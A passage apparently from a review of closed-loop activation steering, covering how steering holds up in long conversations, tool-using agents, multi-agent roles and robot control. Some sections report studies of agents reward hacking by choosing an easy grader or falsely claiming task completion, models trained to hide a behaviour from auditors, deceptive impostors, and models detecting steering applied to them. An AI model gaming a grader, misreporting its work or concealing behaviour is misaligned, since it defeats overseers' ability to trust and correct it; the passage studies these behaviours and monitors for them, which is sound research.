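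In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered toward the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt scored 75, up from 0 for the first, though it still contained a reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, improved their answers in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. When the prompt also told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses and improved its answer in 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, with or without the instruction.

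A restart could be a response to the altered activations or only to the off-topic text the model has already written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The text alone is therefore enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to succeed.

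It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterward, while the push continues. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences could keep it on course. The researchers tested this on 447 episodes by scoring what the model wrote under steering in three situations:

| What came before the scored text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
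| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic context accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be stronger context than ordinary on-topic text, or that correcting itself may engage other mechanisms in the model. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because they count an episode only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, while the other two rows include continuations whether or not they succeeded.

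They also looked for features that contribute to restarts and found 26 whose activity differed between responses paired with the right prompt and responses paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful ones from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower the rate. On 20 new prompts from other subjects, removing the 26 features cut successful restarts by 30% to 45%. The features evidently play a part, but most restarts still happened without them. Roughly half of the features were more active on off-topic text and half on relevant text, so they don't look like a single detector.

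In control terms, the model is a second controller whose target is answering the user's question, and the steering is a disturbance. At 3.8%, this resistance hardly weakens steering, though the figure excludes unannounced corrections. These tests only steered the model toward irrelevant subjects. A model steered toward honesty would still be answering the question, so its text would be less likely to trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

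### Whether models detect the push itself

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models notice when someone alters their activations. Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The models detected some of the injections, and Claude Opus 4.1 never reported one when there was none.

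Detection worked best within a limited range of injection strengths. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the model's response and the model did not report anything unusual. With injections at later layers, the model sometimes detected the injection only after it had begun writing about the concept, when it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of this design. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original two-way test, but they also frequently labeled the new trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the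 prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the three-way test.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general, not that the models lack any ability to monitor themselves. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude version that Lindsey used. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that open models can detect that something is wrong without identifying which concept was injected.

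*Latent Introspection* (2026), however, reports that a model could detect earlier injections even though it never wrote any text under steering, so it must have used the stored activations. Training can also improve detection considerably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. When the concept was absent from the training, the models named it correctly 71.2% of the time.

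It makes little difference to someone steering a model whether this ability counts as introspection, because a general sensitivity to anomalies could also trigger a correction. But these experiments asked models to report steering, not to resist it, so they don't explain the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues saw. Off-topic text can produce such restarts without any steering.

### User messages as disturbances

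Lu and colleagues measured how conversations move unsteered models along the Assistant Axis. Another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They repeated this for three target models and three simulated users. The models stayed close to their usual character while coding and writing but moved far away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

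To find the cause, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per target model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the model's next position on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. This fits with each message largely setting the model's position, because the change would then also depend on the previous message, which the prediction left out. A conversation may therefore drift mainly because the user's messages become more emotional or philosophical, not because the model drifts steadily by itself. However, the simulated user was responding to the model's earlier replies, so those replies could still add to the drift by prompting such messages.

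This is a problem for a controller that uses the error in the last reply to correct the next one. Suppose an emotional message pulls the model's position down by 4 and a practical one doesn't change it. After each reply, the controller calculates how far the latest message pulled the position and sets the next push to cancel that amount.

| Pulls from four messages | Errors without control | Errors with control |
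|---|---|---|
| −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4, 0, 0, 0 |
| −4, 0, −4, 0 | −4, 0, −4, 0 | −4, 4, −4, 4 |

The controller reduces the error when successive messages are similar and increases it when they alternate. Let ρ be the correlation between the pulls of successive messages. If the pulls average zero and their variance stays the same, the controller multiplies the variance of the error by 2(1 − ρ), so it reduces the error only if ρ is above 0.5. Canceling only a fraction ρ of the last pull multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², which is never worse than doing nothing. At ρ = 0.6, the full correction leaves 80% of the variance and the partial one leaves 64%. Even a well-tuned controller of this kind fails to correct for the first message of a new type, which could be the one in which a user mentions suicide.

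A controller can avoid the delay by measuring the model as it reads the new message. Capping does this by checking the projection at every token.

User messages can also move a model back toward its usual character. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and the model moved away from its usual character. Ordinary requests for explanations and advice gradually brought it back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

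### Replaying conversations with capping

Lu and colleagues tested capping by resending the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that family members were worried. The unsteered model called the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In the insider trading conversation, capped Qwen still took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

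In that last replay, the model's measured position also stayed in its normal range. Lu and colleagues measured it at a middle layer but capped Qwen at later layers. Capping later layers can't directly change the middle layer's activations, either in the same pass or in those already stored. The position must have improved because the capped model wrote different text and then read it back, so feedback through the text helped the steering in this case.

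Replayed user messages don't change in response to the model's new answers. A user who got a careful answer at the third turn might have calmed down, in which case the later messages in the replay put more pressure on the model than a real conversation would. Or the user might have argued with the answer and pushed harder. Lu and colleagues report that the fixed messages did not badly disrupt the flow of the conversations. But the replays show only that capping improves replies to a given series of messages, not how a conversation with a capped model would develop. They also cover just a handful of chosen cases, with simulated or role-playing users.

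### Steered conversations with a responsive user

Herbster and colleagues tested steering in conversations where a simulated user responded to the assistant. One copy of a model acted as the assistant, with a malicious system prompt and steering to counteract it, while an unsteered copy played the user. In 20 honesty scenarios, the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure in each of five turns. In 40 compassion conversations, a distressed user sought support over ten turns.

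On Llama 3.3 70B, fixed steering and both conditional rules, target steering and mirroring, restored honesty and compassion throughout, but they differed in how repetitive the text was. Herbster and colleagues counted how often a reply reused sentences or four-word sequences from earlier turns, which becomes more common in any long conversation. Repetition was highest with fixed steering, lower with target steering, and lowest with mirroring. In the honesty test, replies with mirroring were about as repetitive as those from an unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

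All three methods kept the text coherent over the five honesty turns. Over the ten compassion turns, coherence declined with fixed steering but not with the conditional rules. The longer conversations may have caused the decline, but the two tests also used different steering directions and strengths. Unlike the conditional rules, fixed steering also acts on tokens that already show the trait, and the repetitive text it produces then becomes context that makes more repetition likely.

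The users in these tests wanted honesty or sympathy, so their messages supported the steering. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, also tested users who opposed it. They used two pairs of conflicting values, universalism against power and self-direction against security. They steered three models toward one value in a pair while a simulated user spent ten turns arguing for either that value or the opposing one. All three models favored universalism and self-direction to begin with. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favored won on average in 39 of 48 comparisons, whether the steering or the user was pushing for it.

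System prompts often lost their effect as conversations went on. In one test, a prompt steered Qwen3 14B toward self-direction while the user argued for security. On a scale where zero means no preference, the model scored 2.10 in its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. If only the first reply had been tested, the prompt would have looked clearly successful. Part of the drop was unrelated to the prompt, since the model's preference also weakened after the first reply in unsteered conversations.

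Difference-in-means steering faded less but often made the text incoherent. The table gives average coherence, out of 100, for conversations in which the user agreed with the steering.

| Model and target value | Unsteered | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, universalism | 93.0 | 24.5 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, power | 93.0 | 84.8 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, self-direction | 83.5 | 87.7 | 84.1 |
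| Qwen3 14B, security | 83.5 | 25.0 | 46.3 |

The worst replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. A developer who tested only one direction of each conflict could easily have missed this repetition.

The adaptive rule multiplies the strength by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the activation already points toward the target. Liscio and colleagues conclude that adapting the strength delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. But the adaptive rule always steers more weakly than the fixed one, and at half the strength when the activation's projection onto the target direction is zero, so some of its advantage may come from weaker steering rather than feedback. The finding that activation steering fades less is also uncertain, because it relies on a moderately accurate probe, which might still classify text stuck in a loop as expressing the value.

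### How much depends on the direction

Steering with a fixed strength can hold up over a long conversation. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, build a direction from the difference between the target concept's mean activation and the average over many concepts. They then remove its components along directions in which the other concepts vary more than the target does. This is meant to take out incidental features such as topic and writing style.

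One experiment steered Qwen3 8B toward five concepts for 20 turns, using a fixed series of follow-up questions. The table shows the share of replies that were both fluent and about the target concept.

| Method | First turn (%) | Last turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | 93 | 80 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers | 52 | 37 |
| Difference in means | 36 | 10 |

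Difference in means and the new method both add one vector at one layer, with a strength chosen from first-turn results. With difference in means, the replies fell into loops and the score dropped to 28% of its initial value, while the new method kept 86% of its initial score. The new method's replies expressed the concept slightly more often at the end than at the start, so its decline came from less fluent writing. A cleaner direction evidently reduces the damage that builds up over a conversation, even without feedback. However, the test covered only five concepts, and the scripted questions included no arguments against the steering.

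Steering can also fade because researchers developed it on single replies. *DIAL* (2026), a trained steering method, scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked separately, and its score was 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version trained with earlier conversation turns included in half of its requests stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Most steering directions also come from short, separate texts, so some of the fading in long conversations may be avoidable.

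### Pushing less often

If the effects of repeated steering add up, one remedy is to steer fewer times. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored values of one token once, after the model has read the prompt. Later tokens still draw on the altered values, but the method makes no further changes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compared short bursts of ordinary steering with steering throughout the reply, on four models and five tasks. Short bursts, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more of the model's general ability for the same change in behavior. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) instead steered strongly at first and more weakly as the reply went on, which reduced repetition.

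Whether brief steering is enough probably depends on the behavior. The first words of a reply can determine whether a model refuses, as Mishra and colleagues showed by forcing replies to begin with "Here". But a reasoning model may recheck its work at many points in a response. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the reasoning of a small Qwen3 model by adding a vector at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens. This cut the length of answers to grade-school math problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points because the fixed vector discouraged useful checks as well as unnecessary ones.

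A schedule of weaker or fewer pushes still doesn't adjust to what the model writes. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a paper on long medical reports, argues that a fixed vector becomes unreliable once the model's text departs from the reference text used in training. It replaces the vector with a small network that computes each push from the current activation, so the push can change as the report develops.

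## Steering agents that use tools or work with other agents

A language model becomes an agent when its outputs are actions, such as running code, searching the web, buying a product or handing work to another agent. After each action, the model reads the result and decides what to do next. A mistaken action can be harder to correct than a bad reply in a chat. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file may not be able to recover it.

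Evaluators usually judge agents on whole tasks, so small error rates add up. Suppose steering spoils 2% of an agent's actions, and a single spoiled action ruins the task. Over 30 actions, the chance of finishing falls to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, so the real loss may be smaller, but we can't infer the success rate per task from the success rate per decision alone. Each steered decision also affects later ones. For example, an agent steered away from a search makes its remaining choices without the page it would have found.

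### Suppressing tool calls over whole tasks

Models often call tools when they could answer without them, which takes time and costs money. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried to reduce these calls in five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tool was code execution for math problems, web search for questions about recent facts, and a question to the user for vague requests. Each run continued until the model gave a final answer, so the results cover whole tasks.

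The prompt made the model start every turn with a heading that named its next move, such as reasoning, code or search. All the headings begin with the same marker, and the model chooses between them right after it. Chen and colleagues used example runs written by GPT-4o to compute the average activation at markers before reasoning headings, then subtracted the average at markers before tool headings. They added this difference-in-means vector at one layer, only at the marker, with a strength of 1. The table shows the results before and after steering.

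| Model | Math accuracy (%) | Code calls per problem | Recent-facts accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.3 → 11.8 | 3.90 → 0.56 | 49 → 39 | 1.67 → 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 → 48.3 | 1.93 → 0.35 | 56 → 45 | 2.05 → 1.50 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.0 → 43.5 | 2.35 → 0.52 | 59 → 47 | 1.19 → 1.20 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 76.0 → 65.4 | 1.55 → 0.13 | 62 → 49 | 1.73 → 1.48 |
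| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.5 → 63.2 | 3.53 → 0.82 | 63 → 49 | 2.08 → 1.90 |

On math, steering removed 77% to 92% of tool calls, and four of the five models lost less than 5 points of accuracy. On questions about recent facts, accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the models skipping searches they needed, but that explanation doesn't fit every model. Mistral Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points, and Llama 70B searched only 9% less and lost 14.

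A reverse test also suggests that the intervention itself harms performance. When Chen and colleagues removed each activation's component along the vector, the models called tools more often than without steering, but their accuracy on recent facts fell by 9 to 15 points. On vague requests, Llama 8B scored 54.8 without steering on one measure of how many missing details it recovered. The score fell to 16.3 when steering made the model ask fewer questions and to 15.5 when it made the model ask more. Asking more questions shouldn't by itself make a model learn less from the user. The vector gives good control over the number of calls, but steering also affects how well the model uses them. Chen and colleagues chose which layer to steer based on how much steering reduced tool calls, not on accuracy.

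On Llama 8B's math problems, the vector still removed 64% of tool calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON, a data format without headings such as "Code". Accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that steering at the marker affects the decision to use the tool, rather than only suppressing the word "Code". The effect also depends on the format, since a vector built from JSON runs removed only 15.5% of calls when used with the headings.

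The direction that best detected the model's decision between code and reasoning was again not the best one for changing it. On the 70B model, a linear probe separated code headings from reasoning headings almost perfectly, but steering along its direction left 1.24 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.24 when steering along the difference in means.

### Flipping a single tool call

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a single decision, whether a model calls a tool or answers directly. They defined the need for a tool separately for each model, because a strong model may not need a calculator for a problem that a weak one gets wrong. A model needs the tool for a question if it answers incorrectly in at least one of ten attempts without it.

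Researchers tested four models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and on 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, with a search tool. The models' decisions about whether to use the tool didn't match whether they needed it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Some models called tools too often and others too rarely. Qwen3 8B used the calculator without needing it on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama 3.2 3B needed it but didn't use it on 39%.

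Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. Both were often accurate, but their directions were nearly at right angles at the last token in the late layers, where the model selects its next word. In most mismatched cases, the first probe correctly predicted the need, but the model acted against it. Cheng and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

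That name assumes that the model knows whatever the probe can detect. The researchers trained the probe on the true need, so a more accurate probe automatically attributes more of the errors to "doing". With a perfect probe, every error would count as a failure to act on knowledge, even if the model never used the information.

The steering test pushed activations along the second probe's direction, using only cases where the model had chosen wrongly. The first two columns of results show how often steering reversed the choice. The last column comes from a different method that leaves activations unchanged and forces or blocks the token that starts a tool call, depending on the first probe's prediction.

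| Questions and model | Unneeded calls stopped by steering (%) | Needed calls started by steering (%) | Mismatched choices, before and after forcing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.8 → 14.8 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3 8B | 94.5 | 100.0 | 41.6 → 9.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1 | 98.4 | 28.7 → 15.9 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B | 97.0 | 66.2 | 30.5 → 19.9 |

Steering can therefore reverse this decision almost every time. But the test includes only wrong choices, so every reversal is a correction. A push strong enough to reverse nearly all the wrong choices would probably reverse many right ones too, so a controller has to detect which cases to steer. The last column gives an idea of how accurately it could do this. Forcing always follows the first probe, so the remaining mismatches, 9% to 20% of cases, are the probe's own errors. These errors limit control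 here more than the strength of the push does.

These experiments scored the choice to call a tool, not whether the final answers improved. Cheng and colleagues list long tasks with many turns as future work.

### Past experience as a steering vector

Agents can often do better on a task by drawing on earlier attempts at similar ones. Developers usually store this experience as written advice and add it to the prompt. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) store it as activations instead.

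The steering method NPM compares activations from successful and failed attempts at the same task. Within a failed attempt, it also compares useful steps with steps where the agent repeated a command or triggered an error. For a new task, NPM finds the eight most similar past tasks and extracts the main direction along which their good and bad activations differ. It adds this direction at three neighboring layers while the agent writes.

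To choose the strength, NPM limits how far steering may change the probabilities of the next token. It measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / P_α(x))

where P(x) is the probability of token x without steering and P_α(x) its probability at strength α. From a fixed list of strengths, NPM takes the largest that keeps D at or below a threshold. Suppose the agent's next word is "take" with probability 0.9 and "open" with probability 0.1. A push that changes these to 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.12, and one that makes them equal has a divergence of 0.37. With a threshold of 0.2, NPM would use the weaker push.

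This limit guards against the garbled text that strong steering produces. It also restricts steering when the agent is confidently wrong, which may be when the agent most needs correcting. For example, lowering the probability of a wrong choice from 0.99 to 0.4 produces a divergence of 0.86. The limit applies to next-token probabilities, so it doesn't bound how much the agent's actions change over a task of up to 50 turns.

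Zhao and colleagues tested NPM in four simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows results for Qwen3 8B. ALFWorld scores are the percentage of tasks completed, and the others are average rewards.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
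| No memory | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
| One fixed difference-in-means vector | 47.0 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| NPM | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| NPM and written workflows | 66.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 41.9 |

The fixed vector helped with household tasks but cut the shopping reward by more than half. On all three models tested, its average was lower than that of an agent with no memory. NPM raised the average on all three, so steering can improve success on whole tasks, though written workflows raised the average more. Unlike the fixed vector, NPM uses similar past tasks, and it also computes the direction differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

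Combining NPM with written workflows gave the best average on every model, but some of the differences are small. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, in which case the combined method would have solved only five more tasks than workflows alone.

In one example, an agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. The agent given written instructions tried to pick up the second CD, failed, and then kept trying to put a CD it didn't have into the safe. The agent with NPM also failed to pick up the second CD, but it then put the first one away and went back for the second. Zhao and colleagues name as a limitation that NPM's vector doesn't change during the task, so it steers the agent the same way when the agent is searching for an object as when it is putting one away.

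### Keeping team members to their roles

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions. In a team of agents that writes software, for example, the code reviewer should comment on the code but not rewrite it. When agents do each other's work, they duplicate effort and add conflicting text to the shared record.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, built a steering vector for each role from the difference between activations with and without the role's instructions. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability p that an agent is overstepping its role. At every token, their method adds

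α · p · v

to the activation, where v is the role vector. If the probe reads 0.9, the push is nine times as strong as at 0.1. This is feedback, with one token as the time step.

The researchers ran 1,200 software tasks on two systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, and had GPT-4o judge whether agents overstepped. Quality is the average of the software's completeness, executability and consistency scores. The table compares the scaled push with a fixed push, an on/off push applied when p is above 0.5, and three methods that don't steer activations.

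| Method | Tasks with overstepping, ChatDev with Qwen 7B (%) | Quality | Tasks with overstepping, MetaGPT with Llama 8B (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 42.7 | 0.755 | 25.3 | 0.685 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.9 | 0.813 | 18.8 | 0.724 |
| Judge each reply and redo bad ones | 15.3 | 0.811 | 15.3 | 0.745 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5 | 0.830 | 19.3 | 0.722 |
| Fixed steering | 5.9 | 0.821 | 6.8 | 0.742 |
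| On/off steering | 9.8 | 0.822 | 10.5 | 0.751 |
| Scaled steering | 7.8 | 0.838 | 7.8 | 0.761 |

Fixed steering prevented the most overstepping but produced worse software than scaled steering. Yang and colleagues saw fixed steering occasionally make agents produce nonsense when they were already keeping to their roles.

Even so, fixed steering achieved about three quarters of the quality gain of scaled steering on both systems, so most of the benefit came from the role vector and the rest from feedback. Scaled steering cut the average time per task on ChatDev from 341 to 211 seconds, while judging and redoing replies raised it to 461.

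The feedback covers only an agent's role, which the probe estimates from activations while the agent writes. Nothing in the loop checks whether the program runs. Yang and colleagues trained the probe on the last token of finished transcripts but use it on unfinished ones, where it may be less accurate. In one example, the estimated probability began to rise before the reviewer wrote any code, early enough for steering to stop it from doing so.

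### Steering against reward hacking

An agent reward hacks when it scores well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. To make reward hacking easy to observe, Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, added actions to ALFWorld that let an agent choose an easy grader or claim that its task was complete. They tested versions of a Qwen model fine-tuned on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples.

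Steering subtracted a reward-hacking direction from the activations, either always or only when a gating score crossed a threshold. Always-on steering produced the largest reductions in reward hacking. In the version that hacked most, it lowered the score earned without real success by 2.2 and also reduced easy-grader choices and false claims of completion. In another version the reduction was only 0.8, and gated steering was less consistent.

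These results don't include success rates for the steered runs, so it's unclear whether an agent that stopped choosing the easy grader did the household task properly or just did less. Wilhelm and Kao call steering "an intervention probe, not … a complete mitigation", meaning they used it to test whether the direction affects behavior.

Gating may be difficult partly because of the measurement. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average reading on the activation monitor, 0.97, but chose the easy grader at just 1% of steps. The version that hacked most had a reading of 0.89 and chose the easy grader at 22.5% of steps. The monitor evidently detects an effect of the training that doesn't always lead the model to choose the easy grader.

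Wilhelm and Kao also tested how well the monitor predicts an agent's next action. When they flagged the riskiest 20% of steps by activation readings alone, they caught 20% of the steps that came before a bad action, the same as random flagging would. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, raised this to 31%. For explicit reward hacking, activation readings alone caught 68%. The additions lowered that to about 60%, although they slightly improved a measure that covers the whole ranking. Most of the hacking came from one version of the model, so the readings may have done well partly because that version's readings differ from the others'.

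### Honest impostors

Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty direction in a text version of Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among crewmates and must lie to avoid discovery. They steered only the two impostors, using target steering and mirroring, the two projection rules that skip tokens already on the honest side. On Llama 3.3 70B, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirroring. The win rate also rose on Qwen3.6 27B.

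The steering direction came from single replies about concealed mistakes, but it carried over to a long game in which no scripted prompt told the model to be dishonest and lying was a way to win. This is much stronger evidence than another test on single replies, though it is evidence of control over a trait, not over a strategy. An impostor's strategy depends on deception at many points, so a push that removes deception ruins it at each of them. Making an agent carry out a chosen strategy would be harder, because the agent would have to do different things at different times, such as staying quiet early on and accusing a particular player later, and a constant push toward honesty can't specify that sequence.

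The win rate also doesn't show how the impostors lost. They may have confessed, or they may have played badly in other ways, for example because they were confused. Losing doesn't show that they had stopped trying to win either, because steering may only have made them worse at the lying that winning requires.

Another agent can also use honesty steering as a tool. In AuditBench, an investigator agent questions a model trained to have a hidden behavior and not to admit it. When the investigator could steer the model toward honesty with either projection rule, it found the behavior in about 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% when it used the original benchmark's honesty-steering tool. The steered model only has to reveal information, because the investigator chooses the strategy.

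### Correcting agents with text messages

A controller can also correct an agent without changing its activations. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this by inserting a message into the agent's context between two steps, which it calls "steering". The method shows what feedback can achieve when each time step is a whole action.

The VoS system is based on an experiment with 1,864 agent runs from three benchmarks. The researchers went back to every step before the last in each run, inserted a message and let the agent finish from there. They did this with four kinds of message: the agent's own reflection, a critic's feedback, advice based on past failures, and an action written by a stronger model. They used the roughly 82,000 resulting runs to measure how much a correction at each step changed the final score.

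Corrections were often harmful. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a message at a random step lowered the score of runs that would have succeeded, by up to 0.14 on Gemma and 0.32 on Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 70% of runs succeed on their own, and a correction rescues 20% of failing runs but ruins 10% of successful ones. Correcting every run changes the success rate by

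0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01

so the corrections do slightly more harm than good. If a monitor selects 60% of the failing runs and only 10% of the successful ones, the change is +0.029.

Knowing that a run will fail isn't enough to tell where to correct it. Li and colleagues computed 14 measures of the model's uncertainty at every step. Combined, these could be used to identify failing runs moderately well, but the best measures for that were not the best for identifying the steps where a correction helped. Even the best measure ranked the steps of a failing run only slightly better than chance. VoS therefore learns from the measured outcomes to predict the benefit of a correction at each step. It intervenes only if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, which is set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs.

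The table compares VoS with two earlier systems that intervene when the agent is uncertain. AUQ has the agent reflect, and ReDAct hands the action to a stronger model. All three correct the agent during the run. The scores are percentages on each benchmark's own measure.

| Benchmark and agent | No correction | AUQ | ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
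| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

After a run finishes, VoS can also return to the most promising step and try again from there. This raised scores by 8.7 points on average, compared with 6.9 for corrections during the run. But it requires an environment that can be restored to an earlier state. That is possible in a simulated shop, where a reset cancels a purchase, but may not be once a real agent has sent money.

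The share of the gain that comes from feedback varies by agent. On ALFWorld, a policy that always intervened during the run raised Qwen's score from 52.5 to 69.0, nearly as high as VoS, so most of the benefit came from the messages themselves. The same policy raised Gemma's score only from 74.5 to 76.6, and choosing when to intervene accounted for most of VoS's gain.

Feedback can therefore help without any access to activations. When Yang and colleagues compared fixed and scaled pushes on activations, feedback accounted for the smaller part of the gain. Acting on activations can also add something that text does not. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding NPM to written workflows raised average scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, even though its direction stayed fixed throughout each task. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of correction directly, which would require using the same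 monitor and intervening at the same steps, once with a message and once with a push on the activations.

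## Closed-loop steering of robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and usually the arm's current position, and it outputs the arm's next movements. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, output movements as tokens. Others, such as π0.5, have a second network that starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a short sequence of movements, called a chunk.

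Both kinds of model contain a transformer, so steering methods for language models need few changes to work on them. These models are also a good test of closed-loop steering, because height and speed have units and can be measured at every step, independently of what happens inside the model. A controller can compare each measurement with a setpoint, and researchers can use the same measurements to check the controller.

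Early steering of VLAs was open-loop. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for neurons that promote words such as "slow" or "up" and held their activations at a constant value. On a real arm, the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path and the "slow" neurons shortened its proposed movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, so it doesn't show how steering would have changed what the camera saw next.

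### Feature-observability and feature-controllability

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts two definitions from control theory. A feature is any measurable attribute of a run, such as how high the robot lifts a bowl or which object it picks up. Let x be the activation at one layer, averaged over all tokens, and ξ the value of the feature.

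- The feature is feature-observable at that layer if a single function f gives f(x) = ξ for every input in a stated collection.
- It is feature-controllable to a target set if a single rule for editing that layer's activations brings ξ into the set for every input.

Unlike ordinary controllability, feature-controllability requires one rule that works for every starting state, so it amounts to having a working controller. In practice neither feature-observability nor feature-controllability holds exactly, and the researchers report how accurate the observer is and how often the controller succeeds. Timing also matters, because early in a run the activations may not yet show how the robot will grasp a mug, and steering can't undo a grasp after it happens.

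The observer is linear, ξ̂ = w·x + b, and the controller applies LiSeCo's correction with two limits, ξ_min and ξ_max, instead of one. When the estimate is too high, it adds

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) · w / ‖w‖²

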